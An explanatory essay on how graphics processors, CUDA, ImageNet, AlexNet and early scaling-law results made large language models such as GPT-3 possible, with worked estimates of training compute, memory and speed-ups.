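# How graphics processors, large datasets and early scaling results made large language models possible

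## What training a large model requires

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text by assigning a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that could come next in a passage. It produces sentences, answers and working code by picking one of these words or pieces, adding it to the passage and repeating the calculation. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. The best-known early example is GPT-3, which the American company OpenAI announced in May 2020. It contains 175 billion adjustable numbers, about ten times as many as any comparable model before it.

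Three developments preceded large language models. Graphics processing units (GPUs), chips designed for drawing images, became programmable for general arithmetic. Researchers assembled far larger datasets than before. A few groups also found that the errors of neural networks shrink regularly enough to forecast as the networks, their data and the computation used to train them grow. Judging whether these developments made large language models likely, whichever laboratory went first, requires knowing roughly how much calculation, memory and text it takes to train a model the size of GPT-3.

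### Parameters, loss and tokens

A neural network makes a prediction by passing numbers through a series of layers. In a language model, the input numbers represent a piece of text. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a grid of stored numbers, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear function, such as replacing every negative result with zero. Without the non-linear function, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer, because multiplying by two grids in turn is the same as multiplying once by their product.

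The stored numbers are the network's parameters. *Deep learning*, a 2015 review by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, compares them to knobs that determine how the machine turns inputs into outputs. Training adjusts them automatically, starting from random values. The training program takes a small batch of examples, computes the network's predictions and measures the error. It then works out whether slightly raising each parameter would raise or lower that error, and moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers it. If one parameter is 0.50 and the error would rise by 2 for each unit added to it, the program lowers it slightly, say to 0.48, and adjusts all the others in the same step. It then repeats the process with the next batch.

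Researchers call the error measure the loss. For a language model it is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what came next, averaged over many positions in the text. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, one in a hundred gives 4.6, and a probability of one gives zero.

A language model predicts tokens, the pieces into which software splits text. Common words stay whole, and rarer ones are split into fragments. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), a paper from OpenAI, used web text containing 16.2 billion words, which became 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 per word. The vocabulary had 50,257 different tokens, so a model that gave each of them an equal chance would have a loss of about 10.8. The text itself supplies the right answer at every position, so nobody has to label it.

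### Why many processors can share the work

GPT-3 is a transformer, a network design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. Each layer has an attention step and a feed-forward step. In the attention step, the calculation for each token draws on the earlier tokens in the passage and gives some more weight than others. The feed-forward step passes each token separately through two large grids of parameters. During training, a transformer can process all the tokens in a passage at once, whereas the recurrent networks common before it had to process them in order.

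Nearly all of this computation is multiplication by matrices, which are grids of numbers. To get one output, the computer multiplies each input by the matching entry in one row of the matrix and adds up the products. Each output uses a different row. In GPT-3, the first feed-forward matrix of each layer turns 12,288 inputs into 49,152 outputs, so it has about 604 million entries. None of these outputs depends on any other, so thousands of small processors can each compute a share without waiting for one another. NVIDIA (2017) listed 5,120 such processors, or cores, on the V100, the data-centre GPU on which OpenAI later trained GPT-3.

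Chips can also divide the work by splitting a batch. Each chip processes different passages, and the chips add up their proposed adjustments before any parameter changes. At full size, one batch for GPT-3 held 3.2 million tokens, or about 1,600 passages of 2,048 tokens. Beyond a certain size, a larger batch mostly repeats information that a smaller one already gave. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that one to two million tokens best balanced time against computation for their largest models. Parameter updates have to happen one after another, and at 3.2 million tokens a batch, GPT-3's training took more than 90,000 of them.

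Training a large model also requires more memory than a single chip has. Li, in *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, a post for the GPU company Lambda, calculated that GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take up 700 gigabytes at the usual four bytes each. A V100 had 16 or 32 gigabytes, according to its data sheet (NVIDIA, 2019), so the parameters alone would fill more than twenty of the larger chips, and training must also store intermediate results. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, describe splitting the model both within each matrix multiplication and across layers, in a way that kept data transfer between chips low. Such transfer is slow. Even the fastest-connected V100 could exchange data with other chips at only 300 gigabytes a second, compared with 900 for reading its own memory. Ten thousand GPUs in separate computers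 would therefore not have been enough. OpenAI needed a cluster with fast links between the GPUs, and engineers who could program it.

### Counting the arithmetic

Researchers measure the work of training in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one addition or one multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point. (FLOP per second is a speed, and the two are easy to confuse.) For a transformer there is a rule of thumb:

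training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The factor of six comes from the matrix multiplications. When the network makes a prediction, it uses each parameter once per token, for one multiplication and one addition, or two FLOP. The computer then works backwards through the network to find the adjustments, which takes two more calculations of about the same size for each layer. One finds how the loss depends on the layer's parameters. The other finds how the loss depends on the layer's inputs, a result needed for the same calculations in the layer before. The three calculations, at two FLOP each, add up to six FLOP per parameter per token.

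The rule leaves out the part of the attention step that compares tokens with one another. Brown and colleagues justified this by saying that attention typically takes less than 10% of the total computation. For GPT-3, the fuller formula given by Kaplan and colleagues adds only about 1.4% to the computation needed for a prediction, because the omitted part grows with the length of the passage while the rest grows with the size of the matrices, and GPT-3's matrices are very large. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022) similarly reports that more efficient forms of attention save almost no computation in models above 100 billion parameters.

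GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and its training covered 300 billion tokens (some 200 billion words, at the ratio above):

6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

Brown and colleagues, who used the more exact count of 174.6 billion parameters, give 3.14 × 10²³.

Published estimates of how long one GPU would need to train GPT-3 differ by a factor of five, because they assume different speeds. Li assumed 28 trillion FLOP a second for a V100 and got 355 years, a figure that many people have repeated since. That speed is theoretical. Li doubled the chip's rated speed for 32-bit numbers to allow for training with 16-bit ones. *Carbontracker* (2020) got about 77 years by using the highest advertised speed of any V100, 130 trillion FLOP a second, which assumes that the chip's special matrix circuits are always busy. The best figure is in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*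 (2021), which reports that OpenAI measured 24.6 trillion FLOP a second, a fifth of the advertised peak. At that speed one V100 would need about 405 years, and OpenAI used 10,000 of them for 14.8 days.

About 350 to 400 years on one GPU is a fair estimate for the final training run alone. Teams first try out many settings, usually on smaller models, and rarely publish how much computing those trials use.

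The rule also needs care with models that do not use all their parameters on every token. Google's T5, from 2019, has one half that reads the input and another that writes the output, so each token passes through only half of the parameters and the factor drops from six to three. The rule overestimates computation much more for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a small selected part of the network. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* lists GShard, a Google translation model with 619 billion parameters, at 1.33 × 10²² FLOP. GShard has more than three times as many parameters as GPT-3 but took about one twenty-fourth of the computation to train. Comparing models by parameter count therefore makes sense only among dense models, which use every parameter on every token.

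Within those limits, the rule has remained accurate enough that researchers still use it. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for scaling research, starts from the same factor of six.

### Power laws

The rule estimates the resources needed to train a model. Whether the model justifies them depends on how much the loss falls, which a power law, a relation of the form y = a·xᵇ, can help describe. In a power law, multiplying x by a given factor always multiplies y by a fixed factor, whatever the starting value of x.

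Kaplan and colleagues found that, with ample data, doubling a language model's parameters multiplies its loss by about 0.95. A loss of 3.00 would fall to 2.85 after one doubling, 2.71 after two and about 1.8 after ten, roughly a thousandfold increase in parameters. Each gain is smaller than the last and costs twice as much, but the gains are predictable. The relationship is a power law, which forms a straight line on a chart with logarithmic axes, so a team can train a handful of small models, draw the line through their results and estimate the loss of a large model before paying to train it. Researchers call such a measured line a scaling law.

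Predicting a larger model's loss by extending the trend from smaller models is still uncertain. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that the trend must flatten before the loss reaches zero, and researchers cannot determine from small models where it will. They also cannot tell from the predicted loss which tasks the larger model will be able to do.

### Preconditions and what follows from them

Training GPT-3 required fast parallel arithmetic. A processor that did one billion floating-point operations (FLOP) per second would have needed about ten million years to train it. GPUs in particular were not strictly necessary, since Google trained its large models on tensor processing units (TPUs), chips of its own design, but most other organisations used GPUs.

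But hardware was not sufficient, as figures in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* illustrate. In December 2019, some months before OpenAI announced GPT-3, Google trained a chatbot called Meena on 1,024 TPUs for 30 days. The training used 1.12 × 10²³ FLOP, more than a third of GPT-3's total, but Meena had only 2.6 billion parameters. By the rule above, the same computation spent on GPT-3's 300 billion tokens would have trained a dense model of about 62 billion parameters, at a time when Google's largest dense model, T5, had 11 billion. Fitting such a model into memory would have taken serious engineering, and Google may have had good reasons to prefer a small model that was cheap to run. Still, it's hard to argue that a shortage of computing power held Google back.

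Training a large model also took confidence that scaling would work, according to people who watched the field closely. In his 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that Google's two main AI laboratories had the hardware, budgets and people to match GPT-3, and lacked only this belief. He called this a hardware overhang, meaning that enough computing power exists for a result but nobody has yet used it for that purpose. The essay also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said of neural networks in general that the ideas were already there, but data and compute had been missing. Once these arrived, he said, the remaining ingredient was "conviction".

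Both men had reasons to see it that way. Sutskever was describing a successful bet that he had helped to make. Gwern was judging other companies' beliefs by what they published and what their researchers wrote online, and he hedged his claim. A laboratory that does not build something may lack faith in it, but it may also lack evidence or have better uses for the money.

For each episode in this history, it helps to ask separately who had the processors, data and engineers, who had evidence that larger models would keep improving, and who acted on it. One group can have the resources while another has the evidence, and a group with both can still not act.

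The answers bear on how long the result would have been delayed without the group that went first. If only that group had the means, the delay would have lasted until another group could afford the work. If several groups had the means and the evidence but only one acted, the delay would have lasted until another group decided to try, and the timing of that decision is much harder to estimate than chip prices.

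## CUDA and the first neural networks trained on graphics cards

The GPUs that trained GPT-3 descend from chips made for video games. A game redraws the screen many times a second, and each time the computer must calculate a colour for every pixel, often a million or more. One pixel's colour rarely depends on another's, so a chip can calculate a great many at once. Each pixel can take a while, as long as the whole picture is ready in time. Makers of graphics chips therefore gave up speed on single calculations to fit more processors on each chip.

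By 2008, GPUs had very different designs from central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips that run most programs on a computer. *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2010) compared NVIDIA's GeForce GTX 280, a gaming card from 2008, with Intel's Core i7-960 CPU. The CPU had four cores, while the GPU had 240 much simpler ones that ran at less than half the speed. The GPU could also read its memory more than four times as fast.

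Graphics cards were cheap because gamers bought so many of them. *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms* (Steinkraus, Buck and Simard, 2005), a paper from Microsoft Research and Stanford University, put the price of a high-end card at $200 to $500. By contrast, the three researchers had found special machines for machine learning to be expensive, poorly documented and obsolete within a few years, and one of them had worked on several such failures.

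### Arithmetic disguised as drawing

Before 2007, a programmer who wanted a GPU to multiply matrices had to write the calculation as instructions for drawing an image. Steinkraus and colleagues used pixel shaders, short programs that the card runs once for each pixel of a triangle to calculate its colour. They stored their matrices as textures, the images that a game pastes onto surfaces. Then they told the card to draw a triangle big enough to cover a rectangle of memory. For each pixel, the shader read numbers from the textures, multiplied them and wrote the result as a "colour", which the card held as four numbers. The finished rectangle of colours contained the product of the matrices.

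This method handled multiplication well but addition poorly. Each output of a network layer is a sum of many products, but a shader working on one pixel could not read the results for neighbouring pixels. Steinkraus and colleagues had to draw the products first, then draw repeatedly to add them up. Training a network with only two layers took about twenty different shaders.

The gains from training on graphics cards were modest. The test network learned to recognise handwritten digits, with a 3-gigahertz Pentium 4 CPU as the baseline. When the first layer had 1,000 outputs, an NVIDIA GeForce 6800 Ultra ran the training 3.3 times as fast as the researchers' own CPU code. But Intel's tuned mathematics library made the CPU 2.2 times as fast, which reduced the card's advantage to about 1.5 times. With 200 outputs, the tuned CPU was faster. A card from ATI, NVIDIA's rival, ran seven times as fast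 as the basic CPU code, but it kept only 24 bits of each number instead of 32. Training consists of many tiny adjustments, and rounding them made the finished network about twice as error-prone.

Oh and Jung (*GPU implementation of neural networks*, 2004) reported a 20-fold speedup from using an ATI graphics card in a text detection system.

### What CUDA cost

Ian Buck, who co-wrote the 2005 paper, had written his Stanford dissertation on general computing with graphics chips. The dissertation presented Brook, an extension of the C language that let people use a GPU without thinking about graphics, according to BTW Media's *Jensen Huang's long CUDA bet turned the GPU into a computing platform*. Buck moved to NVIDIA and later managed its software for GPU computing.

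NVIDIA announced CUDA on 8 November 2006, together with a C compiler for its GPUs (NVIDIA, 2006). The first cards to run it were the new GeForce 8800 models, priced at $599 and $449 and aimed initially at "hardcore gamers", according to the Associated Press' *Nvidia Unveils Latest Graphics Chips* (2006). A full release followed in 2007, and version 1.0 extended support to NVIDIA's smaller GeForce 8500 and 8600 cards.

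In *Scalable Parallel Programming with CUDA* (ACM Queue, 2008), Buck, John Nickolls and two colleagues explained why Nvidia created CUDA. Researchers wanted to use the GPU's speed for work other than graphics, but programming it through graphics commands was notoriously difficult. The paper listed successes in medical imaging, molecular simulation and astrophysics, but none in neural networks.

Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2026 (*Transcript for Jensen Huang*) that CUDA raised the company's costs by 50% at a time when its gross margin was 35%. At that margin, a product that sells for $100 costs $65 to make, and a 50% increase brings the cost to $97.50, which fits his remark that CUDA consumed all of the gross profit. Gamers had no use for CUDA and would not pay extra for it. NVIDIA put it on every GeForce card anyway, because Huang thought developers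 would only write for a platform that many people already owned. The company also taught classes at universities.

Sales to gamers had funded the parallel chip, but NVIDIA's shareholders bore the cost of making it programmable. Huang recalled that the company's market value fell from $6–8 billion to about $1.5 billion. He was speaking from memory nearly twenty years later, and the slump overlapped with the 2008 financial crisis, so it's unclear how much of it CUDA caused.

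### Multiplying a matrix by a vector in CUDA

Suppose a network layer turns 1,024 inputs into 4,096 outputs. Its matrix has 4,096 rows of 1,024 numbers, one row for each output. The calculation in CUDA goes roughly as follows.

1. The main program, running on the CPU, copies the matrix and the list of inputs into global memory, the large memory on the graphics card.
2. It launches a kernel, a function that many threads run at the same time. A thread is one sequence of instructions. Here the programmer asks for 4,096 threads, one per row, in 32 blocks of 128.
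3. Each thread works out which row is its own from its block number and its place in the block. Counting from zero, thread 5 of block 3 takes row 3 × 128 + 5 = 389.
4. The threads of each block copy the inputs into shared memory, a small, fast memory that only their block can use. Then they wait at a barrier, a point that no thread may pass until all have reached it.
5. Each thread multiplies its way along its row, keeps a running total and writes one output to global memory.

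A CUDA thread could keep a running total, which had taken shader programmers repeated passes. The programmer's main remaining concern was memory. Fetching a number from global memory can take hundreds of clock cycles, and every thread needs the same 1,024 inputs. At four bytes each, these fill 4 of the 16 kilobytes of shared memory that a block on the GTX 280 could use. The matrix entries stay in global memory, since each thread uses its row only once. The card reads them fastest when neighbouring threads read neighbouring locations, so the matrix is best stored column by column. While some threads wait for data, the hardware switches to others, which is why a GPU with 240 cores benefits from thousands of threads.

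CUDA also has restrictions that suit neural networks. Blocks must not depend on one another, so the card can run them in any order on whichever processors are free, and the same program runs unchanged on a larger card. Threads run in groups of 32 that carry out the same instruction together. If threads in a group need different instructions, the card runs the alternatives one after another, which takes longer. Neural networks avoid this delay because every row of a matrix needs the same instructions.

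The two backward calculations in training can be written in much the same way. Many researchers never wrote these kernels themselves, because NVIDIA supplied a library of matrix routines.

### Raina, Madhavan and Ng, 2009

In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (2009), Raina, Madhavan and Ng at Stanford used CUDA to train deep belief networks, which learn from unlabelled examples one layer at a time. The program calculates a layer's outputs from an example, reconstructs the example from those outputs, and adjusts the parameters to make the reconstructions more like the real data. Published networks of this type had between 1.6 and 3.8 million parameters, and the group wanted to train one with 100 million. They argued that in language tasks, simple models trained on far more text had beaten more sophisticated ones.

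Raina and colleagues compared a GTX 280 with a dual-core 3.16 gigahertz CPU in the same machine. They tried two well-optimised matrix libraries on the CPU and reported the faster result. The training examples were patches of natural photographs, processed in batches of 192. The table gives the time to process one million examples, including moving data to and from the card.

| Inputs × outputs of the layer | Parameters | Dual-core CPU | GPU | Speed-up |
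|---|---|---|---|---|
| 576 × 1,024 | 0.6 million | 497 s | 38.6 s | 12.9 |
| 1,024 × 4,096 | 4.2 million | 2,987 s | 184 s | 16.2 |
| 2,304 × 16,000 | 37 million | 93,586 s | 1,376 s | 68.0 |
| 4,096 × 11,008 | 45 million | 125,381 s | 1,726 s | 72.6 |

The largest layer took 29 minutes on a graphics card, compared with almost 35 hours on a conventional processor. The speed-up depended on large matrices. Connecting each output only to a small patch of the image, which replaces one large matrix with many small ones, reduced it to about 10 times. For sparse coding, a different method that describes each image as a combination of a few building blocks, the speed-up was between 5 and 15 times.

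They also found that transferring data could take much longer than the calculation itself, so they kept all parameters on the card throughout training. In their example, multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices took about 20 milliseconds, with only 0.5% of that spent on arithmetic. That figure can't be right, because it would require more than twenty times the card's peak speed, but keeping the parameters on the card was still good advice.

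The experiment measured speed only. Whether a network with 100 million parameters would be any better remained a guess.

### Cireşan and colleagues, 2010

In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), Cireşan, Meier and colleagues in Lugano, Switzerland, tested whether a plain neural network could match the accuracy of more elaborate methods if it was big enough and trained for long enough. Every unit in one layer of the network was connected to every unit in the next. They used MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, on which the best results over the previous decade had come from increasingly elaborate methods.

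They trained five such networks, with 1.34 to 12.11 million parameters, on a desktop computer with a GTX 280. A network with so many parameters and so few training images can memorise the answers. To prevent this, the program rotated, stretched and warped all the images again before each pass, so the network almost never trained on the same image twice. The warping imitated the small, uncontrolled movements of a hand.

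The best network misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits, an error rate of 0.35%. Training it took 114.5 hours. The GPU ran the network's calculations 40 times as fast as the CPU, so the same training on the CPU would have taken roughly half a year.

The previous records were 0.39% and 0.40%. Cireşan and colleagues called their result significantly better, but a difference of four digits in 10,000 could easily be luck. It matters more that a plain network matched the specialised ones, and that bigger networks did better. Across the four networks whose layers narrowed towards the output, the error fell from 0.49% to 0.46%, 0.41% and 0.35% as the parameter count rose about ninefold. Depth alone did not help, since a network with nine equal hidden layers and 8.86 million parameters had an error of 0.44%.

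*Deep, Big, Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010) concluded that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software". That probably gives hardware too much credit, since the method also relied on image-warping techniques that other researchers had published in 2003. A follow-up, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011), combined several networks and beat all previously published methods on MNIST.

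### Were the comparisons fair to the CPU?

Lee and colleagues at Intel thought claims of this kind were badly inflated. They ran 14 common calculations on a GTX 280 GPU and a Core i7-960 CPU, after tuning the code for both chips. On average the GPU was 2.5 times as fast. For matrix multiplication, the calculation that matters for neural networks, it was 3.9 times as fast, at 364 billion FLOP a second against 94 billion. They blamed the larger claims partly on studies that compared carefully optimised GPU code with unoptimised CPU code.

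Intel sold CPUs and so had an interest in this result. NVIDIA replied, in comments carried by the news site DV Hardware in *Intel: GPUs are only up to 14 times faster than CPUs*, that the GTX 280 was already a generation old, and suggested that Intel had run the GPU code without optimising it. The first point is reasonable, though it matters less here because both neural-network papers used the same card. The second doesn't fit what Lee and colleagues describe. They used the best GPU code available for matrix multiplication and left out the time for moving data to the card, which favours the GPU. Researchers at IBM, which also made CPUs, had doubts too. In *Believe it or Not!*, Bordawekar, Bondhugula and Rao (2010) reported an arithmetic-heavy program on which CPUs with several cores could match a GPU.

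Raina and colleagues took more care than most, but their headline speed-up of 70 times still overstates the GPU's advantage. Between the second and third rows of their table, the number of parameters grows by a factor of 8.8. The GPU's time grows by a factor of 7.5, about as expected, but the CPU's grows by a factor of 31. The speed-up therefore rose from 16 to 68 mainly because the CPU slowed down so much, perhaps because of a memory limit. If the CPU's time had grown in proportion to the parameters, the speed-up would have been about 19. Against a good CPU with four cores instead of two, it might have been 10.

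The 40-fold speedup in Lugano is harder to judge. Cireşan and colleagues wrote that vector instructions, which apply one operation to several numbers at once, could speed up CPU code by a factor of four at most, and that spreading the work over several cores was "not easy". If their CPU code used neither vector instructions nor multiple cores, a perfectly tuned version on their four-core chip could in theory have run 16 times as fast, which would shrink the GPU's lead to a factor of 2.5, though no real program would achieve the full 16-fold gain.

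A fair estimate of the GPU's advantage over the CPU is therefore a factor of 4 to 10. A researcher buying hardware in 2009 may well have gained much more, because the real alternative was whatever CPU code the laboratory already had, and Cireşan and colleagues pointed out that clusters of ordinary computers lost too much time in communication. But the factor of 4 to 10 is the better measure of how much GPUs changed the course of events. Cireşan and colleagues estimated that computing power per euro grew 100 to 1,000 times per decade. At that pace, a factor of 4 to 10 equals about two to five years of growth. CPUs might well have taken longer to catch up, since the speed of a single core had already stopped rising quickly.

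### The hardware lottery

Some suspect that neural networks owe their success to the chips that happened to be available. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title term for cases where an idea wins because it suits existing hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. She adds that these lotteries can delay progress by making good ideas look like failures.

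Cireşan and colleagues in Lugano trained their neural networks with a method they called "ancient". Plain deep networks had seemed no better than shallow ones, and the field had largely moved on to other methods, particularly support vector machines, which separate categories by finding the widest gap between them. Researchers could not easily tell whether deep networks did not work or only needed more training than a CPU could provide, until GPUs made it possible to train them for long enough to find out.

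Hardware also influenced which methods researchers chose. In 2005, Steinkraus and colleagues considered support vector machines, decision trees and several other methods for the GPU, but ruled them out because they needed to read memory too often. Anyone with a graphics card at the time therefore had a reason to prefer neural networks, regardless of which method was better.

It's much harder to show that a worse idea won. CUDA soon opened GPUs to some of the rejected methods, and Raina and colleagues cite a 2008 paper that ran support vector machines on them. GPUs also sped up deep belief networks at least as much as plain ones, yet on MNIST the plain networks in Lugano overtook networks that had first learned from unlabelled data. MNIST measures a method's errors, not its speed. Still, if GPUs drew talent and effort towards neural networks, the other methods may not have reached their potential,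 and no benchmark can measure that.

The word "lottery" also suggests that researchers have to take whatever chips they get, but *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) objects that they can influence hardware design too. Buck's move from Stanford to NVIDIA is an example. However, he and his colleagues were designing for scientific computing in general, so it was lucky for neural networks that the same chips multiplied matrices well. Luck plays a smaller part today. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that companies now optimise chips for transformers, which could hold back alternatives such as text diffusion models.

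The move to graphics cards seems to have depended little on any one research group. People at Microsoft, Stanford and Lugano, as well as Oh and Jung, all ran neural networks on graphics cards within about six years, well before the success of AlexNet, an image-recognition network of 2012, led the rest of the field to do the same. NVIDIA would have been harder to replace. Without CUDA, researchers would have had only pixel shaders and speedups like the factor of 1.5 that Steinkraus and colleagues got over tuned CPU code, until another company paid for a feature that its customers had not asked for.

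## ImageNet and AlexNet

Cireşan and colleagues had trained 12 million parameters on only 60,000 pictures of digits, by warping the pictures in new ways before every pass. Warping works well for ten simple shapes, but photographs of everyday things vary far more, because the same dog can stand, lie down, face away or be half hidden by a sofa. In 2009 the standard collections of labelled photographs held only tens of thousands of images, so graphics cards could already train larger networks than the data could support. A group at Princeton University under Fei-Fei Li set out to build a much larger collection, called ImageNet.

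### Collecting and labelling the images

ImageNet takes its categories from WordNet, a database of English that groups nouns with the same meaning into sets and arranges the sets in a hierarchy. A husky is a kind of working dog, which is a kind of dog, and so on up to mammal. WordNet has about 80,000 of these sets. *ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) describes a plan to find 500 to 1,000 good photographs for most of them, about 50 million in all.

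The ImageNet group began by sending the synonyms in each set to several image search engines. Each engine returned at most a thousand images per query, so the group added more queries. For "whippet" they also searched for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound", and they translated the words into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. After removing duplicates, they had more than 10,000 candidate images per category on average, but only about one in ten search results matched the category.

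The group paid people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that offers short tasks for small payments, to check the candidate images. Each worker saw the definition of a category, a link to Wikipedia and a set of images, and marked those that contained the object.

Workers made mistakes, and some ignored the instructions. They also disagreed, especially about narrow categories such as Burmese cats. Deng and colleagues therefore had several people vote on each image. They first had at least ten workers vote on each image in a small random sample from the category, and used those votes to calculate how likely an image was to belong to the category after any combination of yes and no answers. A single yes made it 85% likely that an image showed a cat, but only 69% likely that it showed a Burmese cat. After three yeses and no noes, the figures were 99% and 90%. For the remaining images,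 the group collected votes until the probability passed a fixed threshold, so harder categories received more votes.

A separate group of people then checked 80 categories and found that 99.7% of the images were correctly labelled. The 2009 version held 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories, about 600 in each. At 10,000 candidates per category, workers may have looked through more than 50 million pictures to find them. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, calls this "ghost work", a term that anthropologist Mary Gray and computer scientist Siddharth Suri coined for the hidden human labour behind automated systems.

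ImageNet's creators hoped to reach 50 million images within two years but did not. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012), which introduced AlexNet, describes a dataset of over 15 million images in roughly 22,000 categories. "Training on ImageNet" usually means training on a smaller set, used in the annual competition that ran from 2010 to 2017. This set had 1,000 categories, with about 1.2 million images for training, 50,000 for tuning and 150,000 for the final test. More than fifty institutions had entered the competition by 2014, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014).

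The usual score is the top-5 error, the share of photographs for which the correct label is not among a program's five best guesses. The score allows five guesses because a photograph often shows more than one thing but has only one label.

### Why vision researchers doubted that more examples would help

Most computer vision researchers at the time thought that people had to design a vision system by hand, from a detailed understanding of the task, as Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017) recalled in a new prologue to their paper. They said the leading vision conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks for images, on the grounds that a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system. On that view, a few thousand photographs are enough to test a design, and millions more add little.

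The winners wrote the prologue's description of their opponents, so it may be biased, but other evidence supports it. For the 2010 competition, the ImageNet organisers supplied ready-made SIFT features for every photograph. These features describe the pattern of light and dark around selected points, using a method designed by hand. Entrants could train a classifier on these features without using the pixels.

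The 2009 paper gave the doubters some support. Deng and colleagues tested two simple methods that label a new animal photograph by finding the most similar ones in the database. Adding photographs improved the results. But the method that used SIFT features, with only 100 photographs per category, beat the method that compared shrunken images pixel by pixel using all the photographs. A sceptic could fairly have concluded that better features mattered more than a bigger database. Neither side had tried a method that learned its own features from all those photographs.

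### The layers of AlexNet

AlexNet is a convolutional neural network, a design that dates to the 1980s. In a fully connected layer, like those of the digit networks in Lugano, every output has its own parameter for every input. A convolutional layer instead uses filters, which are small grids of parameters that the program slides across the image, multiplying and adding at each position. Because a filter's parameters are the same at every position, a filter that responds to a vertical edge can detect one anywhere in the image. This design needs far fewer parameters, but it assumes that nearby pixels are related and that a useful pattern can appear anywhere.

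The network takes in an image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 numbers. The first layer has 96 filters of 11 by 11 pixels, which move four pixels at a time and so produce 96 maps of 55 by 55 numbers. After the first, second and fifth layers, a step called max pooling shrinks the maps by keeping only the largest number in each 3 by 3 patch. The last pooling step leaves 256 maps of 6 by 6 numbers. Three fully connected layers turn these into 1,000 probabilities, one for each category.

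The filter sizes in the paper are enough to work out where the parameters and the arithmetic go:

| Layer | Filters or outputs | Parameters | Multiplications per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, convolutional | 96 of 11 × 11 × 3 | 0.03 million | 105 million |
| 2, convolutional | 256 of 5 × 5 × 48 | 0.31 million | 224 million |
| 3, convolutional | 384 of 3 × 3 × 256 | 0.88 million | 150 million |
| 4, convolutional | 384 of 3 × 3 × 192 | 0.66 million | 112 million |
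| 5, convolutional | 256 of 3 × 3 × 192 | 0.44 million | 75 million |
| 6, fully connected | 4,096 | 37.7 million | 38 million |
| 7, fully connected | 4,096 | 16.8 million | 17 million |
| 8, fully connected | 1,000 | 4.1 million | 4 million |
| Total | | 61 million | 724 million |

AlexNet's convolutional layers hold less than 4% of its parameters but account for more than 90% of its computation. They also matter for accuracy despite their small size. Krizhevsky and colleagues found that removing any one of the middle layers raised the share of wrong first guesses by about two percentage points.

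Most earlier networks passed each result through an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends. On the flat parts, changing a parameter hardly changes the output, which gives little indication of how to adjust that parameter during training. AlexNet instead replaces negative results with zero. In a test on a smaller network, this change alone cut the number of training passes needed to reach a given training error by a factor of six. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that they could not have experimented with networks this large without it.

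### Two cards with three gigabytes each

AlexNet was too big to train on one GeForce GTX 580, a gaming card with 3 gigabytes of memory. The parameters take up only about a quarter of a gigabyte, but training also has to store intermediate results for a batch of 128 images. Krizhevsky and colleagues therefore split the network across two cards, with half of the filters on each. The cards exchanged results only before the third layer and in the fully connected layers, which limited the slow transfers between them. The filters in the second layer are 48 deep, although the first layer produces 96 maps, because each filter receives only the maps on its own card.

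Splitting the network across two cards lowered the top-5 error by a modest 1.2 percentage points compared with a one-card network that had half as many filters in each convolutional layer.

Training took five to six days and made 90 passes through the 1.2 million images. At 128 images a batch, that is about 840,000 parameter updates, roughly nine times as many as GPT-3's training used eight years later with far larger batches.

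### Keeping the network from memorising the answers

A label chosen from 1,000 classes carries about 10 bits of information, so the 1.2 million training labels supplied about 12 million bits to set AlexNet's 61 million parameters. Krizhevsky and colleagues used three main methods to keep such a large network from overfitting, or memorising its training images.

AlexNet's first method of reducing overfitting was to vary the training images. The program shrank each photograph to 256 by 256 pixels and trained on randomly placed squares of 224 by 224, half of them mirrored, which gives 2,048 overlapping versions of every picture. The computer's CPU prepared these versions while the GPUs worked on the previous batch, so they added no training time. Without them, overfitting would have forced the group to use a much smaller network.

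The program also shifted the colours of each image at random, along the directions in which colours vary most across the training set, because a change in lighting doesn't change what an object is. These shifts lowered the share of images whose top prediction was wrong by more than one percentage point.

The last measure, dropout, was new. The program switched off each output of the first two fully connected layers with a probability of one half, choosing again for each image, so that no part of the network could depend on another particular part. Those two layers hold almost nine tenths of the parameters, so memorising was most likely to happen there. Dropout roughly doubled the training time, but the network overfitted badly without it.

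### The result in 2012

A single AlexNet had a top-5 error of 18.2% on the 2012 competition data. Averaging the predictions of five such networks lowered the error to 16.4%, and adding two networks pre-trained on the full 15 million images in 22,000 categories lowered it to 15.3%. The second-best entry, which combined several classifiers trained on hand-designed features, had an error of 26.2%.

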